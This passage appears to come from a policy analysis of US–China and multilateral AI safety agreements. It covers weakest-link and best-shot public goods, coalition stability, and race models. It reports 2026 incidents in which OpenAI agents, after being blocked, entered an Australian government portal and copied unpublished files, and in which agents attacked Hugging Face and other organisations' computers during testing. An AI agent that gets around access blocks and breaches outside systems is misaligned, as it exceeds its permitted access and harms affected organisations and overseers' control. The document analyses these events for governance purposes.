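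The versions would have very different effects. Taken literally, the first would rule out the US Navy's practice of letting some ships' guns fire automatically at incoming missiles. The third would change almost nothing, because no army launches a major operation without people. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

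The two leaders probably said something similar about human control, but so far only the American side appears to have called it an agreement on military AI. They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where China could confirm Bessent's version or say nothing about it.

### Why the United States refuses wider texts

The Trump administration gave its reasons early, at the Paris summit of February 2025. Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that large companies sometimes ask for safety rules because the rules protect them from smaller rivals. He also objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies.

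At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated his warning about global governance a year later, after the launch of the Call for Control. He objects to international bodies having any authority over AI, so his objection covers even a text that sets no limits itself but might lead to a regulator.

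On the first full day of Xi's visit in the autumn of 2026, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). Days after the summit he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported, although his government had just agreed to a dialogue on the subject. At APEC he called AI almost completely good with "some bad elements", and said the United States would not permit any "globalist regulation" of it.

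These remarks are hard to reconcile with Bessent's speech of 10 November, in which he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. The administration may accept exchanges of information but not rules, or the Treasury may want more from the dialogue than the president does.

### Why China refuses wider texts

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called for equal rights for all countries to develop AI and a greater voice for developing countries, and it supported discussion within the UN of a new international institution. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, as well as technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt supply chains. The last point is plainly about American chip controls.

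Chinese officials have kept to these themes. On 13 November 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors in Beijing that the two countries should cooperate on AI, but he objected to politicizing the relationship and stretching the idea of security too far (Minh Phương, 2026, *Trung Quốc*). Xi has also promoted a China-designed world AI organization, which Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* described as a counter to the United States.

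Little that China publishes supports Trump's claim that China also wants to leave AI exactly where it is. China asks for more international governance, in forums where it expects to have more influence.

### Fear of losing a lead

The simplest explanation for such limited agreements is that each government fears falling behind and so is reluctant to agree to slow down. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. The day after the meeting, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

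Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Americans would therefore see a limit on training as giving up their lead, while the Chinese would see it as agreeing to remain second.

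A lead can also make talks easier. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American position gives him more leeway to approve the discussions, though Chan still thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely. In July, Chinese commentators gave the opposite explanation, that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Because the two explanations of the same dialogue conflict, neither seems strongly supported.

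Fear of losing a lead is a good explanation for why none of the bilateral agreements limits training, delays a release or lets inspectors into laboratories. But that fear cannot explain why the United States refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement, which would not have slowed down any company.

### Domestic politics

Domestic politics explains that refusal better, because the United States had accepted similar texts until Trump replaced Biden. It also helps to explain language such as "globalist", which is aimed at American voters. Trump has told them that he will not let anyone stifle AI, and he can present a deal with Xi as his own achievement more easily than a UN framework.

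The administration is also divided. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had differed over chip restrictions, although Bessent played this down after Shenzhen. A dialogue run by the Treasury may go further than other departments would like, or produce promises that they later undo.

However, after the Republicans lost heavily in the midterm elections, Trump still told Xi at the Shenzhen meeting that the two countries should maintain their positive momentum. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University took this as evidence that the election result had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. The evidence is weak, though, because the meeting came only weeks after the vote, before the new Congress had taken its seats.

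Domestic politics explains less about China's choices, since its leader has not changed. Officials may well have disagreed in private, but outsiders have little evidence of it.

### Who runs the forum

The third explanation is that both governments care less about what a text contains than about who wrote it and who will apply it. The best evidence is that the United States is now discussing with China subjects covered by texts it declined to endorse elsewhere. The Call for Control asks for mandatory testing of models before deployment, and Bessent wants to compare testing practices with China. The A Coruña declaration includes human responsibility for weapons, and Bessent claims the two countries have agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

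The bilateral versions also contain weaker commitments, which complicates the comparison. Exchanging best practices does not commit either side to test anything. If the United States objected only to using a multilateral forum, it would be willing to accept mandatory testing in a bilateral agreement, and there is no sign that it is. It also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so it does not refuse every multilateral text.

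For China the explanation fits many cases. China stayed out of the American-led military declaration and the Council of Europe's convention, which others had designed, and joined texts at Paris and New Delhi that emphasized access for developing countries. In 2024, despite their rivalry, China and the United States also backed each other's resolutions on AI in the UN General Assembly, a forum both accepted, though the resolutions were shallow.

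The Call for Control asks UN members to explore a new institution, which is close to what China has said since 2023 that it supports, yet China did not sign at launch. It may have disliked that European leaders wrote the text, or it may have disliked the mandatory testing and independent evaluators. If the second explanation is right, China's preference for the UN is partly a preference for forums that are unlikely to impose strict requirements.

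China has asked for more two-way dialogue with the United States, which excludes every other country. Its objection to exclusive groups therefore seems to be to those that leave China out or let others set the terms.

All three explanations have some merit, but fear of losing a lead probably matters most for the gravest risks. A different president could sign more declarations, and a better forum could attract more signatures from China. But either country would still risk falling behind if it held back a model that it believed its rival would build.

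### Would a deal between the two be enough?

Some people conclude that the wider texts are a distraction and that a serious agreement between the United States and China would achieve most of what is needed. They have a strong case. According to Epoch AI's figures, the two countries have most of the world's AI computing power and nearly all of the computing power that developers use to train frontier models. If both governments ordered their companies to stop a dangerous kind of training, most of it would stop.

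Two parties can also bargain more easily than many. An agreement among the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control would have 190 pairs of members who might suspect each other, while an agreement between two countries has only one. Each of the two also knows that its own cheating could end the deal, so it can't expect to go unnoticed among other members or leave the effort to them. Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would cover most frontier developers.

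The Cold War offers some support for agreements between just two powers. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and later agreed to limit and destroy nuclear missiles without waiting for other nuclear states. Two countries can agree on ways to prevent misunderstandings between them without other countries signing. The planned incident channel could work the same way, provided that someone answers and each side believes what the other tells it.

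A deal limited to the two countries would still leave large gaps. Companies in both countries have already released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The two governments could forbid new releases, but they could not recall copies already on computers around the world. If such a model can help with a cyberattack, people could still use it for that after the deal took effect.

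Developers elsewhere could also catch up if the United States and China froze their most advanced models. At an invented rate of progress, where the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves every year, a developer with a tenth of the computing power behind those models would match them in a little over three years. The delay would be valuable but temporary. In principle, the two governments could use their markets and chips to bring those developers into the agreement, but they would need the consent of other governments, because much of the chip supply chain is in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

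Other governments have interests of their own. When an OpenAI agent breached the Australian health portal, Australia most needed a warning, but it would have no place in a channel between Washington and Beijing. States without frontier companies may also see little reason to obey rules that the two leading powers wrote for them. Even the Chinese commentary on the November agenda called for more countries to have a voice.

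The agreement would also have to outlast the two leaders who made it. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He meant this as reassurance, but his term ends in January 2029. A successor could drop an understanding that exists only in fact sheets and a television interview, much as the Geneva talks lapsed after Biden left office. A successor might also want to go much further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. If a future president proposed such measures, China would have to decide whether to trust a promise that another election could reverse.

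## For which AI dangers does one missing power matter most?

If ten states guard against a danger and an eleventh does nothing, the ten may still get most of the protection they wanted, or they may get none. The result depends on how the states' efforts combine, which differs between a biological weapon, a faulty missile warning and an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

### Three ways that efforts add up

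A public good is something that everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under his weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, just as the lowest stretch of a dike determines when an island floods. Under his best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

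Suppose three states make safety efforts of 2, 5 and 9 units. Everyone gets 16 units of safety if efforts add up, 2 if safety depends on the weakest link, and 9 if it depends on the best single effort. If the middle state raises its effort from 5 to 8, the sum rises to 19, but the other two results don't change. If the least careful state instead raises its effort from 2 to 5, safety in the weakest-link case more than doubles.

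In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett applied the same three categories to problems between states. One country could build a system to divert an asteroid and save everyone. Eradicating polio requires every country to take part. Slowing climate change requires the combined efforts of many states, but not all. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make much difference.

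One state's absence does the most harm under the weakest-link rule, but that is also where free riding is least tempting. A state that does too little lowers its own safety along with everyone else's, and others cannot make up for it. Under the best-shot rule, each state can hope that another will provide the good. Hirshleifer showed that people provide too little of a public good in all three cases, with the smallest shortfall under the weakest-link rule and the largest under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern in experiments. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, because it assumes that everyone wants the good, and a government that doubts the danger can ruin a weakest-link agreement without believing it has lost anything.

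Many dangers fall between these types. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) analyses "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contributions matter most but the others still count. Barrett devotes a chapter to mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do. Most AI safety commitments are of this kind, so a state that stays out can cause the harm itself as well as fail to help prevent it.

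*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the value of shared testing and incident reporting depends on whether they cover the actors and activities relevant to a given hazard. The table shows roughly how much one missing power matters for each of five dangers.

| Danger | How efforts combine | Whose absence matters most |
|---|---|---|
| AI help with biological weapons | Weakest link | Any state whose developers release a capable, poorly guarded model |
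| Cyberattack | Weakest link for attackers' tools, mixed for defence | The same states, and those that attack others themselves |
| Loss of control over an AI system | Between a sum and a weakest link | The state with the riskiest frontier developers |
| Autonomous weapons | Mostly a sum | States with large armies or large arms exports |
| AI in nuclear command | A sum over very few states | Any nuclear-armed state |

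### Biological weapons and cyberattack

A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it. If five developers have capable enough models and four train theirs to refuse, he can use the fifth. Better safeguards at the other four may slow him down slightly, but he can still get help. Vision of Earth's online essay *Cooperate or perish* uses biological weapons research within a single country as its example of a weakest-link danger. AI help fits the description even better, because the developer and the terrorist can be in different countries.

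Members may gain some time before the outsider's model is good enough to help someone make a weapon. A weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, which governments can control in other ways. But one missing power with a capable developer could undo nearly everything the members achieve on the AI part of the problem.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that states should start with narrow agreements they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). This ban is a good choice because few governments would openly ask for an exception. But if governments promised only not to build such weapons themselves, the agreement would not cover terrorists. To cover them, it would also have to make developers guard their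 models, including open-weight ones, which is a much more demanding commitment.

Cyberattackers can also pick the least guarded model, but their victims have better defences. A government can secure its own networks even if no other state does. Sometimes a defender even benefits from an outsider's looser rules. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

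Repairing a flaw in widely used software is closer to a best single effort, since one company can find and fix it for users everywhere, though they still have to install the fix. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is roughly right, a shared fix mainly protects organisations that can install it within a day.

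### Loss of control, with a worked example

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, says serious risks arise when a system has a goal its developers did not intend, the capability to pursue it and an environment that lets it act. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports that he thinks some systems will almost certainly be smart enough to get past our defences if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves the problem of unintended goals. This is a forecast, and other experts are less worried. But if he is right, a failure at one developer could endanger people in every country.

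This makes loss of control look like a pure weakest-link problem, but a careful developer does remove its own chance of causing the disaster. An invented example shows how much this is worth. Suppose that only two developers can build a dangerous system, that each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster over some period, and that joining a commitment cuts a developer's own chance to 2%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

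1 − (1 − first developer's risk) × (1 − second developer's risk).

With no members, the total risk is 1 − 0.90 × 0.90, or 19%. The second column shows how the total changes as developers join. The third repeats the calculation for developers with risks of 15% and 5%, again assuming that joining cuts a developer's risk to a fifth.

| Who joins | Risks of 10% and 10% | Risks of 15% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
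| Neither | 19% | 19.25% |
| Only one | 11.8% | 7.85% if the riskier joins, 15.85% if the safer does |
| Both | About 4% | About 4% |

When the two powers pose equal risks, a single member achieves nearly half the reduction that both could achieve together. It cannot do much better alone, because the outsider's 10% would remain even if the member cut its own risk to zero.

The outsider may also respond by taking more risk, perhaps because it sees a chance to get ahead. If its risk rises from 10% to 13%, the total risk is 14.7%, still lower than the 19% when nobody joins. If its risk rises to about 17.3%, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.98 × 0.827, or about 0.81, the same as when nobody joins. Above that level, the commitment increases the total risk.

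When one developer poses more risk than the other, it matters a great deal which one is missing. The riskier developer can provide about three quarters of the possible risk reduction by joining alone, while the safer one can provide less than a quarter. But the safer developer gives up less by joining, so it may well be the one that joins.

These figures assume that the two developers' disasters are independent. In reality, both might fail because they use the same flawed training method. In the extreme case with equal risks, any flaw that defeats a member's safeguards would also defeat the outsider. The total risk would then be the larger of the two, which is 10% with no members or one member and 2% with both. A single member would achieve nothing, making loss of control a true weakest-link problem. If instead the two disasters could never both happen, the risks would add up to 20% with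 no members, 12% with one and 4% with both.

Frontier developers use broadly similar methods, so their failures probably overlap somewhat. One missing developer therefore matters more than the figures for independent failures suggest, although nobody knows how much more.

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

If an army keeps people in charge of choosing targets, it spares the civilians its own weapons would have hit by mistake, whatever other armies do. Each country's participation reduces this harm roughly in proportion to how much its army fights and how many weapons it sells. The absence of the United States or Russia would therefore matter much more than that of Iceland, which has no army.

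Cheap autonomous drones that terrorists could buy are more of a weakest-link problem, because the buyer needs only one willing seller. Rivalry also matters, because an army may drop its own limits if its main enemy accepts none. de Neufville (2021) notes in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* that much of the research on near-term AI races concerns military uses, and that a race is dangerous when one side's interest in winning conflicts with everyone's interest in safety.

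Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so signatures from other states would add little directly to a promise to keep humans in control of these weapons. As in the example above, each of the nine adds its own chance that an AI system will misread radar data or push a leader with minutes to decide towards a launch. One state's restraint helps even if its rivals refuse to match it, and that state benefits directly because it would probably be a target in any war it started by accident.

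No other state can make up for one that is missing. The Lima understanding between Biden and Xi left out Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. A false alarm in Russia could start a war however careful the United States and China are.

### What one state can give to all

Safety research is the best example of a single effort that helps everyone. If researchers in one country find a reliable way to detect that a model is hiding its intentions, developers everywhere can use it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that such advances tend to spread even when intellectual property rules restrict them for a while. They also point out that a powerful state may gain enough from a public good to pay for it alone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint research project that would publish its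 safety findings for everyone, and says that the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups would probably have to start it.

In the invented example, suppose a new method cuts any developer's risk from 10% to 5%, and the outsider adopts it without joining any agreement. The total risk falls from 19% to 9.75%, which is lower than the 11.8% that one member's much stricter commitment achieves. If the outsider doesn't adopt the method, the total risk falls only to 14.5%.

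So the benefit depends heavily on adoption, which no single state can bring about. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that developing better tools for managing risk does little by itself to get anyone to use them, and that some incidents may persist even though known practices could prevent them. Blomquist and colleagues add that safety research can also make models more capable, which gives governments a reason to keep it secret. Hirshleifer's result is also discouraging, since everyone is most tempted to wait for someone else in the best-shot case.

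### Agents that crossed borders in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 showed that a developer's mistakes can affect people in other countries. In mid-June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when an Australian system blocked its access to some data. The agent then got into an old portal run by Services Australia, the social services agency, and copied unpublished health statistics and internal files, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The Australian government believes the agent obtained no personal data.

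OpenAI did not notice until 11 August, when it reviewed what its models had been doing in training. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing a general address for reporting security flaws. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) suggest there were also delays within the Australian government.

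OpenAI's agents had entered at least four Australian government sites by September, according to Infobae. OpenAI also reported an intrusion into a New South Wales crime research database, this time within 48 hours, and credited new real-time monitoring for the faster warning.

The July attack on Hugging Face was much larger, but its target was another American company. Anthropic also reported that systems it was evaluating had reached other organisations' computers after a configuration error gave them internet access. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that these incidents all occurred during testing, before the systems reached customers. A country that regulated only the AI products on sale in its own market would have missed them.

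The damage in Australia was small, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach minor, but the case still shows how little say the victim had. Australia had not approved the test, did not know about it for almost three months and found that the agent had broken no current Australian law. In November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including mandatory incident reporting and a new regulator. With these measures, Australia might get the next warning sooner, but it still cannot supervise a training run in California without help from the company or the US government.

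The incidents are weak evidence about which country's developers are riskiest. They became known largely because the companies monitored their agents and disclosed what they found, and a developer that monitored less carefully would have had less to disclose.

### Can any country contain the risk alone?

In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* called frontier AI a threat "that none can contain alone". Amodei told the same meeting that no leader, company or nation could manage it alone. But Bengio also said that "a handful of companies and countries" were taking reckless risks with humanity's fate. If he is right, the states that host those companies could remove much of the danger without waiting for the rest of the world.

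These two claims are compatible. In the example with risks of 15% and 5%, the government of the riskier developer could cut the total risk from 19.25% to 7.85% on its own. That is far more than any state without a frontier developer could do, but the government could not contain the danger because it could not bring the total below the other developer's 5%.

The American government has already shown that it can act quickly. In June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had found a way around their safeguards. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Foreign users had no say in the decision.

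This supports the view of Blomquist and colleagues that calling AI safety a shared responsibility must not make the leading developers and their governments less accountable. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, raises a competing concern, according to Biometric Update. The network insists that responsibility cannot rest only with the countries that build frontier models, because other countries now depend on AI in public services but have no influence over its design. That is a strong argument for giving those countries a voice, but it does not show that their signatures would reduce the risk by much.

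International cooperation also takes resources, and some problems need it more than others. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compared nine policy areas and found strong benefits from cooperating on model evaluations and incident monitoring, but lower or mixed benefits from cooperating on data privacy and bias.

For loss of control, the absence of the United States probably matters most at present, since its companies have most of the computing power and built the agents in all the incidents above. This judgment is based on where the most capable systems are, and a smaller developer with much worse safeguards could still pose more risk. For biological weapons, having the most capable models matters much less, because a model only has to be good enough to help a terrorist, and it could come from China or any other country whose developers reach that level.

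## Why do states stay out, and what does that do to those who join?

A government may stay out of an AI safety agreement because it thinks the danger is exaggerated. But even a government that fears the danger may do better by staying out and letting others work to reduce it. No world court or police force can make it join or keep its word afterwards. According to Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, an agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that states join and comply because doing so serves their interests.

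### Ten states and one costly measure

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two mathematical models to work out how much such agreements can achieve. A very simple version of such a model has ten equal states. Each can take a safety measure that costs it 3.5 units and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1.

A state that acts alone gives up 3.5 and gets 1 back, so it loses 2.5. If all ten states act, each gives up 3.5 and gets 10 back, a gain of 6.5 each and 65 in total. But each state would do better still if the other nine acted and it did not. This is the "prisoner's dilemma" that the Dutch defence minister had in mind at A Coruña.

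Now suppose some of the states can form a group and decide together. Each member's gain equals the number of members minus 3.5. The smallest group worth forming therefore has four members, who would each gain 0.5. In a group of three, each would lose 0.5.

Economists test whether a group of participating states is stable by asking whether any member would leave and whether any outsider would join. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) calls these the no-exit and no-entry conditions, and argues that groups meeting both are usually small because of free riding.

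None of the four members leaves, because the other three would then stop acting and the leaver's gain would fall from 0.5 to zero. No outsider joins, because an outsider already gets 4 from the group's efforts and would get only 1.5 as a fifth member. A group of five would break up for the same reason, since any member could leave and get 4 while the other four carried on.

The four members get 0.5 each and the six outsiders get 4 each. Their combined total is 26, compared with 65 if all ten acted. With a hundred states, the stable group would still have four members and would achieve only 4% of the possible gain. Barrett concluded something similar from his own models, that self-enforcing agreements can do little when many countries share a resource.

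Changing the cost of the measure gives a stranger result:

| Cost of acting | Size of stable group | Total gain with that group | Total gain if all ten acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

All ten states join only when there is almost nothing to gain from cooperating. When the measure takes little effort and cooperation would be very valuable, two members are enough to make the effort worthwhile, and the other eight can stay out. A long list of signatories may therefore be a sign that the agreement achieves little.

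The example is less discouraging if only two states can do anything about the danger, because neither can leave the work to others. Barrett stresses that the number of players matters a great deal, and that it is a gross error to call every such problem a two-player game. For training frontier models, though, two players is a fair approximation.

### Requiring everyone to join

Negotiators can try to prevent free riding with a minimum participation clause, under which an agreement binds nobody until enough states, or certain named states, have joined. Suppose the clause requires all ten. A state that joins then gets 6.5, while one that refuses gets nothing because the agreement never starts, so joining is clearly better.

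The other nine may not carry out their threat to give up if one state refuses. They would still gain 5.5 each by going ahead without it, and nothing by giving up. A state that expects them to go ahead will refuse and gain 9. After a second refusal, the remaining eight would also prefer to continue, and so on down to four. If one of those four left, the other three would stop.

Barrett thought the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol were wrong to concentrate on targets and timetables and neglect participation and enforcement. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argued that a new climate treaty would have to enforce both participation and compliance, perhaps with trade restrictions, although strong restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy.

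### When the outsider is a rival

The outsiders in the ten-state example benefit from the members' efforts without harming the members. But a country that keeps developing frontier AI while others hold back may also gain military or economic power over them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this by setting a country's security equal to its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's.

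If the multiple is one and two countries both have a capability of 10, each has a security score of zero. The scores stay at zero if both countries advance to 12 or both stay at 10. If one pauses while the other advances, the score of the country that pauses falls to −2 and its rival's rises to 2. The paper concludes that rivals will cut safety work to the bare minimum. But the formula has no term for a disaster that harms both countries, so it leaves out the main reason to pause.

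Adding rivalry to the ten-state example makes the agreement harder to start. Suppose each outsider's lead lowers every member's payoff by 1. A group of four would now lose by acting, and the smallest group that gains has seven members.

If each outsider lowers every member's payoff by 6, even nine members would each lose 0.5 by going ahead without the tenth. They would therefore abandon the agreement, which makes a clause requiring all ten to join a believable threat. The threat works only if the members can see who is holding back and the tenth state prefers the agreement to an open race. A country that expects to win the race may not prefer it.

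### How much safety do racers give up?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

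Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity". At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that suits it best, given what the others are doing. A small cut in safety improves its chance of winning but makes a win more likely to end in disaster.

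If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to the range of skill divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when skill ranges from 0 to 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
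|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Having fewer teams usually does too, although the effect can reverse when skill counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how they compare, because they can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it for them. A leader that discovers a rival just behind it has a strong reason to cut corners.

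This is a problem for commitments to share test results or report incidents, because such reports may also reveal how capable a country's models are. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust and agreements harder to achieve.

### Luck, waiting and the losing side

The result about information depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, a small lead may only slightly improve the chance of winning, or it may almost guarantee victory. They call the second kind of race highly decisive.

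More decisive races, in which luck matters less, are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety improves a state's chance of winning by more. When luck matters a good deal, the race is safer if both states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. A state that sees it is far behind may stop taking risks, and one that sees it is far ahead can be careful and still expect to win. This openness does more harm than good only when the race is highly decisive.

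They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's carelessness can cause one too, both states invest less in safety, because each gets less of the benefit from its own precautions. This version fits AI better, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before anyone had won a race.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe examine when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly close behind, it gambles by deploying a technology it does not yet understand. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the trailing state no longer needs to gamble.

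So a close race can be safer than an unequal one, whereas in the 2013 model a rival close behind makes the leader less careful. The results differ because of the chance to wait and learn. Stafford and his co-authors also found that making a risky technology safer can reduce the overall risk less than expected, or even increase it, if states start using a technology they had been avoiding. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the benefits of sharing safety research with outsiders.

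### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

More recent papers reduce the choice to racing or pausing, and they disagree about whether a country would want to race if it knew its rival had paused. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes it would. The upper row of this table gives his example payoffs, in which the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. The lower row changes only the 20%, to 40%, so one country racing is as dangerous as two.

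| Chance of catastrophe if one races | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Both race | Pause while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

In the upper row, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5, which is a prisoner's dilemma. In the lower row, a country that expects its rival to pause does better by pausing too, and races only because it fears that the rival will. This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. With these figures, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when the chance of catastrophe from a single racer passes 34%.

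*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that countries actually face a trust dilemma. It assigns each country a payoff of 5 if neither races, but only 3 to a country that races alone, because cooperation reduces both the dangers of a race and the risk that an opponent gains a decisive advantage. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which two equal players race even though both expect to lose by doing so. Its basic model treats the speed at which they learn about safety as fixed, so they cannot increase safety by investing in it.

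Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) found in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that either side of this dispute could be right. In their model, racing towards superintelligence carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. Both governments pause if they fear catastrophe much more than losing the race, and both race if they fear losing more. In between, sometimes each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, and sometimes the leader pauses while the country behind races to overtake it. Pausing makes sense in more cases when the countries are less certain that anyone can build superintelligence.

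They also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would make a mutual pause more likely. Their evidence includes expert statements and polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But neither shows how much a government fears a catastrophe compared with defeat by a rival. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

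None of these papers can settle the matter by calculation, because the answer depends on values nobody has measured. Gan says he has no evidence to guide his figures for what a country gains from survival and from control. A government's beliefs about those values may matter more than the true values.

Trust dilemmas and prisoner's dilemmas call for different agreements. In a trust dilemma, a minimum participation clause naming both powers may be nearly enough, because neither is bound until both have joined, and neither gains by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still be tempted to advance secretly after joining, so the agreement also needs monitoring and a credible response to violations. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing possible agreements by how much the first country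 to break one would improve its chance of winning the race.

### Must a broader agreement be shallower?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom explained in a 1996 paper why deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. They also suggested that an agreement might do better to admit only states that could keep to a demanding standard. On this view, the loss from leaving out reluctant states may be smaller than the gain from asking more of the rest.

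Suppose three states would accept mandatory testing of new models for at most 2, 4 and 12 weeks. If all three join and must follow one rule, they can agree on only 2 weeks each, or 6 in total. Without the most reluctant state, the other two can agree on 4 weeks each, or 8 in total. The strictest state alone would test for 12 weeks.

The political scientist Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that this conflict arises only when every member has to accept the same terms. If each of the three states promised what it was willing to do, the total would be 18 weeks, and the reluctant state would add 2 weeks without reducing anyone else's effort. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, has unequal terms. It lets five members keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest.

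Gilligan's reply is persuasive when protection depends on the sum of states' efforts. Against a weakest-link danger such as AI help with biological weapons, where protection depends on the least strict state, the strictest state's twelve-week wait would give much less protection than the total suggests. Rivalry could also lead the state that accepted twelve weeks to withdraw its offer on learning that its competitor would wait only two.

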